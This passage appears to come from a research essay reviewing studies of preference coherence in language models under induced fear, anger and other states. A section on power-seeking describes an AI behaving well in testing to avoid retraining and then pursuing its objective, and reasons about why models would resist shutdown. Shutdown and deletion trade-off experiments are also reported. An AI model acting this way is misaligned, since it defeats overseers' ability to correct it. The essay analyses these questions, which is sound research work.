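where α runs from 0, a perfect prediction, to 1, no allowance for the change of state. Krügel and Uhl reply that a person who has just eaten may know exactly what they will want when hungry and disapprove of it. They would then order the apple to stop their hungry self from having the chocolate.

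The running example shows why the choice alone can't settle this. Suppose the calm model has 10 to spend at prices (1, 2) and buys a bundle that it will receive when afraid. If it predicts its fearful preferences perfectly and wants to satisfy them, it buys (8, 1). With α at 0.5 it buys (5, 2.5), and with α at 1 it buys (2, 4). But it would also buy (2, 4) if it predicted its fearful preferences perfectly and overruled them.

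Data on smokers give some support to the idea of disagreement. Michael Sayette and colleagues asked smokers how much money they would need to put off a cigarette for five minutes during a future craving. Those who had recently smoked asked for less than those who were already craving, but predicted the strength of their future urge about as well. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the smokers who asked for less understood the craving but did not endorse it. However, a person can predict an urge correctly and still misjudge what it will take to resist it.

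Offering people a way to bind themselves to their first choice would help distinguish this view from projection bias, because someone who only wants to satisfy their future preferences has no reason to accept. Krügel and Uhl know of no earlier study of projection bias that made such an offer. They don't deny that the bias exists, but they doubt that it explains repeated mistakes, since someone who keeps ordering winter coats on cold days and returning them on warm ones should eventually notice the pattern.

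Conflict between states also doesn't prove that a person has no overall objective. Someone who orders an apple for their hungry self may be pursuing a single goal, good health, that hunger temporarily obscures. Krügel and Uhl's argument is better read as a case against assuming a unified self than as evidence for several selves.

### Drives in trained networks

Shard theory is an account of how trained neural networks acquire values. It describes those values as shards, which are contextual influences on decisions. A context activates some shards, and rewards during training strengthen or weaken them. A network rewarded for honesty in one kind of task and for winning in another could end up with a shard for each and no general rule for weighing one against the other.

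The AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses a related idea in its behavioral selection model. The model's basic units are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that become active in particular contexts and influence what the system does. A pattern gains influence when training favours the behaviour it produces. A collection of these patterns can earn the same reward as a single goal, as with the agent that wanted only the next stop on its route to D.

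Some supporters of shard theory go further and argue that it may be unnatural for intelligent systems to be strongly coherent, meaning that they come close to maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function. Their main evidence is evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not give them that as a goal. Mammals instead came to value safety, play, friendship and love for their own sake. If training works similarly, a network would acquire many values that once helped it earn reward, and those values would matter to different degrees in different contexts.

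Critics reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice its conflicting motives and resolve them, because the conflicts keep it from getting things it wants. Animals couldn't do this because they can't rewrite their own minds. Supporters answer that a system with changeable values would not want to replace them with one fixed goal, any more than most people would take a pill that turned them into utility maximizers. Critics also point out that such a system could leave its own values unchanged and still build a more coherent successor.

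Neither side has much direct evidence. Evolution is a single case, and it differs from training in many ways. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found fewer contradictions in more capable models, as the critics would expect, but only in a neutral condition.

### Power-seeking with and without a plan

The number of objectives matters for safety because an agent with a single objective has a reason to protect it across contexts. If that objective is the same in testing and in deployment, the agent can behave well in testing to avoid being retrained, then pursue the objective later. It also has a reason to leave itself resources or notes to use in other contexts.

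An agent can have a reason to preserve its objective even if it wants different things at different times. If its objective is to have A happen on Monday and B on Tuesday, it has a reason on Monday to keep that objective intact, because a changed agent might not bring about B. The reason exists because one objective covers both days. A drive that is active only on Monday and does not concern Tuesday gives the system no such reason. If the drive does concern Tuesday, it may give the system a reason to commit itself in advance against whichever drive takes over then, much as a person who has just eaten might try to commit their later, hungry self to an apple.

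Separate drives could still lead a system to seek power. People train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks go better with more money, access or computing power, so training repeatedly rewards steps that gain these things. One argument is that this may eventually produce a drive to gain them for their own sake, which remains active when they don't help with the task. Such a system might acquire extra access in one context and do nothing with it, because acquiring it was never part of a larger plan.

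Sceptics doubt that this view adds anything new. A capable agent facing unpredictable tasks ought to keep some savings and add safety checks to its code, even when it can't say what they are for. From outside, this sensible habit looks like a drive for power. The habit and the drive would lead to different behaviour only where extra resources clearly have no use or put the agent at a disadvantage, and an experimenter would have to build such cases deliberately.

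A more serious reason not to take comfort in the drive-switching view is that agents with different goals may still pursue the same means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a version of this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

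The reasoning rests partly on counting. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and reach one of nine other outcomes. If all rankings of the ten outcomes are equally likely, shutdown comes first in only one in ten. A model that drew a new ranking in every context would therefore resist shutdown in about 90% of them, even though it carried no goal from one context to the next.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result beyond optimal agents. It finds that many decision-making methods are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes, and that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. A language model whose goals change with the prompt seems to fit that description well. But training and prompts do not pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favour power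 is a poor estimate of how often a real model will seek it.

Context-dependent goals might also make a model easier to control. If the prompt determines what the model pursues, developers can add an instruction that overrides the task, such as never to do anything they would object to if they fully understood it. The model might seek more access in each new session, but the instruction would also be present each time. This works only if the model follows the instruction equally reliably whichever drive is active. A frightening document or an unusual role in the middle of a task could activate a drive under which the model gives the instruction little weight, so developers would need to test whether the model obeys it in each induced state.

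## The view that models respond to wording and have no preferences to test

Sceptics doubt that a language model ranks outcomes at all. On this view, a model turns a string of text into an answer that depends on details such as which good comes first, which letter labels it and how the question is phrased. A calm passage and a frightening one are simply two different strings. The model's choices may still satisfy GARP, because responses to wording can be as regular as preferences.

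### How a good fit can arise without a preference

Researchers who fit a utility function to a model's answers usually check it on pairs of outcomes left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by animal species and by country. The fitted utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

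This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 136 policies form 9,180 pairs. Zhou and Ackerman held out 459 of them, but the policies in those pairs also appeared in pairs used for the fit. Suppose a model ignores what each policy would do, scores its description by how pleasant the words sound, and picks the higher score. Its choices would contain no cycles, and the fitted utilities would predict the held-out pairs perfectly. The fit would fail only if someone reworded a policy, or changed the policy and kept the pleasant words.

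In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models choose consistently when an outcome is made better or worse. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. Models then chose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half the trials. Improving an outcome should never make a model choose it less often, so the win rate against each statement should never fall from one rung to the next better one.

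Across 16 model configurations, the win rates passed this test in 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. A model could therefore prefer the improved outcome to the original, the original to some other statement, and that statement to the improved outcome.

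The score can mislead in both directions. A fall in win rate from 0.95 to 0.90 fails the test, even though the model prefers the ladder's outcome both times and there is no cycle. A flat line passes, so a model that always picked the first option would produce a win rate of exactly one half at every rung and score 100%. Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat, and a trend test detected a response to the rungs in only 58% of its cases with reasoning on, so its top score may partly reflect insensitivity to the rungs.

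The rungs did affect the models' choices. When Ajayi and colleagues used them to predict held-out answers, they scored 0.918 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the rungs lowered the score to 0.664. So the models tend to move in the right direction, but often not step by step.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may respond separately to the framing of each comparison, which is close to the sceptic's view. They argue that imprecision alone would affect all subjects equally, whereas models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on life and species and 38% on personal freedom. But the first category contains only four ladders and the second only three, so a few oddly worded ladders could easily explain the difference.

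Zhou and Ackerman found much more consistent ordering in a simpler case, where fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved (mean rank correlation 0.9998). This is compatible with the result from Ajayi and colleagues, because a fitted utility averages over many comparisons, while they score each comparison separately. The number of lives is also an easy cue for a model to follow.

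### Trade-offs over shutdown and deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested choices with stated consequences for the model itself. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the goal of maximizing its total. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a consequence the model might avoid: less computing power, disabled capabilities, human oversight, shutdown, or a chance that someone deletes its weights. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. The prompt rates the consequence from 0 (none) to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

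Eight models and six versions gave 48 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a combination as coherent if choices changed substantially as the level rose, either gradually or at one clear switch. Only five qualified. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the three points until the chance of deletion reached 50%. Another 17 combinations showed weak or unstable trade-offs, and 26 showed none. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude from this that current systems lack a unified preference structure.

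The 26 cases give little support to the sceptic's view. The prompt makes points the goal, so a model that always picks 3 has followed its instructions, and its choices fit a utility function that values only points. In 14 of the 26 cases, choices did not change at any level.

GPT-4o's behaviour at level 0 is more damaging to the claim that models have preferences, because it looks like a reaction to a word. Picking 3 has no drawback at that level, yet the fitted curve for the shutdown game gives GPT-4o only about a 10% chance of picking it. GPT-4o therefore usually gave up points to avoid a shutdown of zero length. The curve for free time implies a similar figure, so it also gave up points for a break of zero length.

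Wording is also a problem for the one gradual trade-off, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the game about disabled capabilities. The prompt for that game defined its scale in terms of shutdown time, apparently by mistake, so it is hard to know what Gemini was responding to.

### Preferences that do not act as incentives

If a model has a preference, it might matter outside the questions that measured it. Zhou and Ackerman had their seven models write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. They promised each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promise.

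They ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| First version | Second version | Wins for the first, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons behind it were ties. It stayed at chance when the gaps in utility were larger and when the models could reason before writing their essays. The models were able to write better essays, since a plain appeal for effort improved them.

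A sceptic would expect this if the fitted utilities describe only how models answer one kind of question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compared the game outcomes that models' elicited preferences predicted with the outcomes their choices produced, and found the most consistent gap in the model's own payoff.

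But a preference can exist without acting as an incentive. The essay prompt told the model to focus solely on the topic, so a model that disregarded the sponsor was following instructions. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome sometimes did matter. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate the model elsewhere, which is a narrower claim than the sceptic's. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but did not reliably predict their performance on tasks.

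### How order, labels and format can imitate a change of state

Suppose a model has no preference between the two goods in the running example and spends 80% of its money on whichever one the prompt lists first. If the calm prompt starts with the second good and the fearful prompt starts with the first, the model makes the same four purchases as in the original table. Each state scores 1 and the pooled choices score 0.8, although fear had no effect on them.

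If the experimenter randomizes the order, the same habit produces violations within a state. At prices (1, 2) the model buys (2, 4) half the time, and at prices (2, 1) it buys (4, 2) half the time. Those two purchases together violate GARP, so if the model chooses once at each set of prices in the calm state, it violates GARP a quarter of the time. The rate is the same when it makes one choice in the calm state and the other in the fearful state.

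Labels and format can have the same effect. In the portfolio experiments, some models nearly always gave the same letter when both options were identical. GPT-3.5's choices became less consistent when Chen and colleagues quoted prices the other way round.

Real biases can also interact. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found order effects that changed direction with the answer format, mostly in GPT-5 mini. They favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when the model restated its answer freely and the last option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Using one format for calm and another for fear could therefore create a difference between the states or hide one. But in the study's initial questions, the first option had an advantage of only 2.1 points, and 83% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts.

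*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked for choices between pairs of cities, names or numbers in many different ways, and found that the prompt controlled which preferences appeared. When asked which item it would put first, the model overwhelmingly followed alphabetical or numerical order. It also seemed to favour the first option more strongly when the question was phrased as a command. The question about the budget should therefore be worded identically in every state.

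A model may also favour a particular word wherever it appears. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) separated this bias from order effects in Gemma 4 by giving it conflicting recommendations, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", in four arrangements. A bias towards one word appears equally in all four, while an order effect changes sign. In a budget experiment, swapping both the names and the positions of the goods would also separate the two effects.

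Averaging over both orders removes some position bias but can also conceal it. A model that always picks the first option splits its choices evenly between the two goods, which looks like indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem with a Claude Opus model whose choices on questions of taste were close to even. Without separate results for each order, such choices could reflect either indifference or a habit of picking the option in one position. Experimenters should report the results for each order before averaging them.

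### Reasoning models and stable responses

If order effects are errors in carrying out a preference, better reasoning should reduce them. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* with 20 models and three pairs of gambles, one of which offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. They reversed the order of the options, turned gains into losses, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs.

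Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made almost the same choices regardless of order, while the choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 depended heavily on it. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference. These results are evidence that order sensitivity is not a permanent feature of language models.

But it does not establish that reasoning models have preferences. The leading ones' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff, and a model can calculate that payoff without wanting anything. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from three pairs of gambles and six of the 20 models were intermediate training versions from one family. Format still mattered too, as open reasoning models chose quite differently when they saw past payoffs instead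 of odds.

The framing result is weaker than the order result. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. But a cautious chooser might prefer a certain gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of gaining 5,000, and also prefer a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. That chooser would score 0 on this pair, even though one stable utility function can produce both choices. Gaining money and losing it are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same outcome.

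Reasoning helps less reliably when there is no payoff to calculate. In the ladder test, it raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest model improved the most, from 25.3% to 58.2%. But it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Another reply is that models do respond to wording, but that this doesn't rule out preferences. A reliable response to wording is a disposition to choose, which is all a revealed-preference test requires. Some of these responses are also sensible. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose a premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than as practical, on average more than twice as often. The change in wording also changed the reason for buying, and people respond in the same direction.

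A utility function can include the purpose of a purchase, just as u(x, s) includes the chooser's state. But if it also includes the exact wording of each question, it can fit any set of answers. A model's disposition to choose one option over another is usefully called a preference only if it carries over to new wordings with the same meaning.

### What the view predicts for induced states

If the experimenter varies order and phrasing equally in every state, the sceptic expects two calm choices to conflict about as often as a calm choice and a fearful one. The stable-preference view leads to the same prediction on this measure. If choices were highly consistent within each state but often conflicted between states, that would count against the sceptic's view, unless the prompts also differed in some superficial way.

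The sceptic also expects any shift in choices to follow a passage's wording more closely than the state it describes. Four passages could test this. Two would describe real danger and two would describe safety, with one of each pair written in alarming words and the other in plain words. The alarming passage about safety might describe actors laughing over fake blood and rubber monsters. Choices should vary with the vocabulary if the sceptic is right, and with the danger described if fear matters. The second result alone would not show whether the passage did more than instruct the model to act afraid.

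Translation is a related test because it changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning roughly the same. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* compared answers to 18 dilemmas in two languages. The average choice rate moved by about 0.20, and each model's answer flipped on two to six of the dilemmas. A change in choices under induced fear would have to be larger than these shifts before anyone could attribute it to the fear.

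Steering leaves the prompt unchanged. If a fear vector changed spending the same way as frightening passages did, in several languages and with the goods listed in either order, the prompt's wording could not explain the change. The sceptic could still argue that the vector makes the model treat every prompt as if it contained frightening words.

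## Whether models stay consistent inside an induced state

Emotion could make a model's choices contradict one another, or it could change what the model prefers while its choices stay coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) link the first possibility to Loewenstein's work on visceral factors and the second to Hermalin and Isen's model of mood. They looked for both in language models primed or steered towards anger, joy, sadness or fear.

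They tested consistency using John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms for choices between lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities), rather than GARP on budgets. A chooser who satisfies all four maximizes expected utility. The questions have no prices, so they cannot be used to calculate a CCEI. The score is instead the share of tests that a model passes.

### Four tests for choices between gambles

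Each axiom had its own kind of question:

- Completeness requires the model to be able to compare any two options. Each question appeared twice, with the options in reverse order, and the model passed if it picked the same one both times.
- Transitivity rules out cycles. The model compared every pair in a set of three, for example a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death.
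- Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse prize is exactly as good as a prize in between. The model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- Independence requires that mixing both options with the same third lottery leaves the preference unchanged. A model that takes $30 over $20 should also take a 67% chance of $30 over a 67% chance of $20 when the remaining 33% pays $10 either way.

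Tak and colleagues tested models from the open-weight families Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Some of these models write out their reasoning before answering, which the study calls thinking, and experimenters can switch this on or off in Qwen3. Thinking models passed more of the tests than the others. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-thinking models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", which goes further than their evidence. The non-thinking models they tested were mostly much smaller than GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason at length before it answers but scored close to 1 on the budget tests of Wang, Yao and colleagues.

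For the emotional conditions, the researchers concentrated on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with thinking on. Priming meant adding an instruction to pretend to be a human feeling the emotion, with sample statements and an adverb that set its strength, from very low to very high. Steering meant adding a vector v to the model's hidden activations h at two of its layers:

new h = h + c × v ÷ (length of v).

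The vector came from a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, and the strength c ranged from 25 to 45. In both methods the model always picked its most probable next word, so sampling noise could not have caused the differences.

Both methods lowered the score modestly, and stronger inductions lowered it more. Tak and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion partly disrupts coherence.

The result is weaker evidence about GARP than it seems, because GARP is a looser standard than the independence axiom. A model can violate independence and still satisfy GARP, as the sleepiness experiment showed. The completeness test measures order effects, so an emotional prompt that strengthened a habit of picking the first option would lower the score without changing any preference. The steered and primed scores are also averages over four emotions, so if fear disrupted choices badly and joy had no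 effect, the average would decline only modestly.

Half of the test questions, those on continuity and independence, also included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, because the researchers needed to know in advance which lotteries the model should rank higher. A lower score on those questions shows that an emotional model follows an instruction less reliably. Only the completeness and transitivity questions generally let the model choose by its own preferences.

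### What fear and anger did to risky choices

To see how preferences shifted, the researchers treated the models with induced emotions as approximately rational and fitted curves to their choices. In the main task, the model chose between a sure amount and a gamble for a larger one. The sure amounts were $10, $20, $50 and $100, and the chance of winning took eight values between 30% and 70%. The gamble's average payoff ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it.

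With no emotion induced, Qwen3 switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their average payoffs were equal. When primed with fear, it almost never gambled, and when primed with anger, it often gambled even when the gamble was worth less on average. Steering shifted choices in the same directions but less than priming did, and the model still gambled more often as the gamble improved. With thinking off, the models' choices often hardly responded to the payoffs, whatever the emotion.

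The fitted curves have two parts. A utility function x^ρ describes how much the model values money, and a ρ below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less. A weighting function

w(p) = exp(−b × (−ln p)^a)

describes how much weight the model gives to a stated chance p. When a and b are both 1, w(p) equals p and there is no distortion.

The neutral model had a ρ close to 1 and an almost undistorted weighting function. As the researchers strengthened the fear vector, ρ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. A 50% chance of $100 is worth as much as a sure $48 at 0.95, and $42 at 0.8. Steering also reduced the weight the model gave to small and moderate chances. Priming with fear distorted the weights far more, so that even a high stated chance counted for little. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, fear priming suppressed gambling so completely that the researchers could not fit a stable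 utility curve.

These two changes may be one change described twice. The sure amount that the model values as highly as a chance p of winning G is

G × exp(−(b ÷ ρ) × (−ln p)^a),

so the points of indifference reveal the ratio of b to ρ but neither number separately. A model with ρ = 0.8 and no distortion of chances would value the 50% chance of $100 at $42. So would a model that values every dollar equally but has b = 1.25. The first explanation is that fear makes extra money matter less, and the second is that it makes winning count as less likely. A state-dependent utility function could describe either, but only the first is a change in what the model wants.

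Beyond a certain steering strength, the model's choices responded less to the payoffs. So the same vector seems to shift preferences at moderate strengths and disrupt choices at high ones, roughly as Loewenstein describes for visceral factors in people. But adding any large vector to a network's activations can damage its performance, so only a comparison with a random vector could show whether the disruption is specific to fear.

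### The model that never gambles

A model that refuses every gamble makes perfectly consistent choices, but only in a trivial sense, as does a shopper who buys equal amounts of every good. This consistency is no evidence that the model weighs anything when it chooses.

The model may still have been weighing the options when it refused, because the gambles were not very tempting. The best of them offered a 70% chance of about $164 in place of a sure $100. A moderately cautious chooser whose utility is the square root of money values that gamble at 0.7 × √164, or about 9.0, and the sure amount at √100, or 10, so it would refuse this gamble and every worse one. If utility is money raised to the power ρ, any ρ below about 0.7 produces the same refusals as a rule to avoid whichever option mentions a chance.

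In a second task with better offers, the model could accept or refuse gambles with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, each between $5 and $14. Fear-primed Qwen3 refused every gamble, including the chance to win $14 or lose $5. A coherent chooser would also refuse them all if it weighted losses more than 2.8 times as heavily as gains. Steering with fear raised the estimated weight on losses from about 1 to about 1.5, so the steered model still accepted the better gambles.

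An experimenter could distinguish caution from blanket refusal by improving the gamble until no plausible degree of caution would justify refusing it, such as a 99% chance of $1,000 against a sure $10. The continuity questions include an even cleaner test, when the chance of $30 reaches 100% and the choice is between a sure $30 and a sure $20. A cautious model should take the $30, while a model that avoids any option with a percentage in it would take the $20.

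Weakening the wording did not reliably weaken the effect, and even mild fear wording could almost completely stop Qwen3 from gambling. If priming had induced something like a degree of fear, milder wording should have had a smaller effect. This is another reason to suspect that the model responds to "fear" as an instruction to play safe, which could have the same effect at any strength.

### Buying and selling within one state

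A different task in the same study offers a more direct look at consistency within a state. The researchers asked Qwen3 for the lowest price at which it would sell a small object it owned, such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for the same object. People usually ask more to sell than they would pay to buy. Qwen3 did the reverse, in every condition:

| Condition | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Gap | Gap as a share of the buying price |
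|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $5.17 | $7.89 | $2.72 | 34% |
| Sadness, priming | $4.45 | $7.44 | $2.99 | 40% |
| Sadness, steering | $5.21 | $9.95 | $4.74 | 48% |
| Disgust, priming | $3.18 | $4.82 | $1.64 | 34% |
| Disgust, steering | $4.12 | $10.14 | $6.02 | 59% |

If the model acted on these averages, a trader could buy the mug from it for $5.17 and sell it back for $7.89. The model would end up with the same mug and $2.72 less, and the trader could repeat the trade. This money pump works within a single state, without moving the model from calm to fear.

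The two kinds of induction affected the pump differently. Priming with disgust lowered both prices by about the same proportion, so the relative gap between them barely changed. Priming therefore seems to have changed how much the model values the objects without changing its existing inconsistency. Steering with disgust lowered the selling price and raised the buying price, which widened the gap to more than twice its neutral size. On this measure, steering reduced coherence more than priming did, although it produced more human-looking curves in the gambling task.

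The comparison is limited because the prices are averages over several objects and wordings, and nobody actually traded with the model. Tak and colleagues suspected that Qwen3 took selling to mean getting rid of something. They tried two other descriptions of the sale, including one in which someone wanted to buy an object the model had received as a gift, but the selling price stayed below the buying price. They suggest that models trained to be helpful may quote prices that seem fair to the other person. If so, the gap between the prices would not measure the model's own valuation in any state.

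### Budget tests under expert roles

Tests of GARP on budgets inside an assigned role are also available, but their results conflict. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini the budget task that Chen and colleagues had used. Instructions cast the model as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no speciality. The biotechnology role stressed safety, ethical compliance and research priorities, and the economist's role stressed cost-benefit analysis and game theory. Each agent completed 100 sets of 25 choices, and the basic agent appears twice in the results:

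| Role | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, second version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialized roles lead to more GARP violations. Both expert roles did have more violations than the second version of the basic agent, and far more than the paper lists from earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues (50 for 347 people and three for 100 runs of GPT). But the first version of the basic agent had more violations than the biotechnology expert and almost as many as the economist. The CCEI does clearly separate the expert roles from the basic agent.

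Those CCEI values are hard to trust. If the counts refer to sets of 25 choices, 12 of the biotechnology expert's 100 sets satisfied GARP and so had a CCEI of 1. Those 12 sets contribute 0.12 to the mean of 0.127, so the other 88 average about 0.008, compared with 0.64 for random choices in the human stress experiment. An expert with unusual priorities, or none at all, should not score that far below chance. Answers that left much of the budget unspent, or a program that misread the answers, would be more likely causes than the role itself.

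The figures for GPT have a similar problem. With only three violations in 100 sets, the mean CCEI could not be below 0.97, but the paper gives 0.873.

Wen explains the low scores as a "rationality shift", in which the expert trades general economic efficiency for the goals of its own field. The paper writes the expert's objective as

α × (goals of the field) + (1 − α) × (general economic rationality),

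and argues that a larger α leads to violations. But a strong taste for safety is still a taste. An expert who always gives safety the same large weight is maximizing a utility function, and its purchases will satisfy GARP however odd they look to an economist. Only a weight that changed from one budget to the next would produce contradictions.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, whose personas also included occupations, found no such drop in CCEI, and their evidence from four models deserves more weight here. But Wen's roles had more explicit priorities, so they are worth rerunning on a current model, with the raw allocations published alongside the scores.

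### A state or an instruction to act one out

*Sparks of Rationality* primed the model by telling it to pretend. A model that follows this instruction may be choosing as it expects a frightened human to choose. A high consistency score would then reflect its beliefs about how frightened people behave rather than its own preferences. People can also play a role consistently without revealing what they would choose themselves.

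The primed models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. In one example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. Under fear priming, it first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human. It then reasoned that fear makes people want security and that money today would feel safer, and it chose the $100.

The steered model also chose the $100, but its reasoning was very different. The reasoning did not mention any request to act afraid, included statements such as "I'm shaking", and soon lost track of the question. It repeated the prompt and considered whether the task was to name the worse option, without settling the matter. If the model was naming the worse option, its choice of $100 today meant the opposite of the primed model's, although an experimenter who recorded only the answers would count both as impatience.

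Tak and colleagues call the first pattern thinking about emotion and the second emotional thinking. They compare priming to using a theory of how feelings affect people, and steering to simulating the feeling. But a fearful tone in the text is weak evidence of a fearful state, because a vector built from emotional writing could make the reasoning sound frightened simply by making frightened words more probable. When the researchers steered only the reasoning, not the final answer, the shifts in choice were broadly similar. Much of the vector's effect therefore seems to come through the text the model writes before answering, as the effect of priming does.

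A model's written reasoning does not always match its answer. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, the neutral model reasoned that it could not receive money and concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", but then picked the $30. The anger-primed model answered "Indifferent" after reasoning that an angry person might no longer care about the options. The anger-steered model picked the $30.

Acting out an emotion can also create incoherence. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, primed with fear, was asked which of two actions was morally better. One would save one life for certain. The other had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second action saves at least three lives, so even a very cautious chooser has no reason to pick the first. The model calculated that the second would save 3.5 lives on average and wrote several times that it was better. It still chose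 the first, explaining that it had been told to pretend to be afraid and that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty. This is one example, but it shows that a role can override a ranking the model has just worked out correctly.

The label on a steering vector is only a hypothesis about what the vector does. Angry people tend to recommend less public assistance for people in financial trouble, but inducing anger in models often made them recommend more, across several model families and with both induction methods. Tak and colleagues suggest that the induced anger may include moral outrage or compassion. A consistency score for "anger" may therefore describe a mixture of states.

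### Checking that the induction worked

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used a subtler form of priming. They asked each model to describe a scene that would make it happy, sad, angry or anxious, in about 100 words and without naming the emotion. They then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to how it was feeling. They never told the model to pretend or to let the scene influence its decisions.

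To check these scenes, the researchers had models rate how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, and angry scenes formed the tightest cluster. They also asked models to name the emotion. Models picked the intended one 96% of the time, and three human readers averaged 95%.

These checks establish that the text expressed the right emotion, but not that reading or writing it changed the model, because the rating prompt was explicitly about the emotion in the text and "not your own emotion".

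The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study how people learn about risk. Players choose repeatedly from four decks. Two pay $100 a draw but carry heavy penalties that make them lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. A good player gradually moves to the $50 decks.

Anger had almost no average effect on performance. Ho and colleagues compared angry and neutral play for four models, each with three ways of keeping track of past rounds. They used four measures of performance over the first 40 rounds, which gave 48 comparisons. Only two differences were significant, both from the same model and setup, and chance alone would produce about that many at the usual 5% threshold.

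Some narrower effects did appear:

- GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad start when angry, in the setup where it kept written notes on its strategy.
- Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry, in the setup where it saw only the history of past rounds.
- GPT-oss-20b did the opposite in that second setup and took longer to settle.

None of this tests revealed preference, since the decks have no prices and the model's knowledge of them changes from round to round. Still, the early settling is a warning that an emotion could raise a consistency score by making a model rigid, because a model that picks the same deck every time looks more consistent than one that explores.

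The contrast with *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that priming may work mainly as an instruction. When told to pretend to be afraid, the model nearly stopped gambling, while an emotional scene with no such instruction barely changed average play. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, and the card game's instruction to maximize points may have overridden the scene. The scene also appeared only once, before 100 rounds of play, so its effect could have faded.

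### Reported feelings and choices

Asking a model how it feels may not be a better check than rating the text, because its reports of feeling may have little to do with its choices. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested the connection between reports and choices without inducing any emotion. They had ten models rate, on a scale from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. The models also chose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles over the same range.

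The ratings depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, the fitted curve put a £1 win at 18 and a £10 win at 29. When it rated all the amounts in one prompt, the curve put those two wins at 5 and 42. An experimenter comparing a frightened model's ratings with a calm model's would therefore have to use the same format for both.

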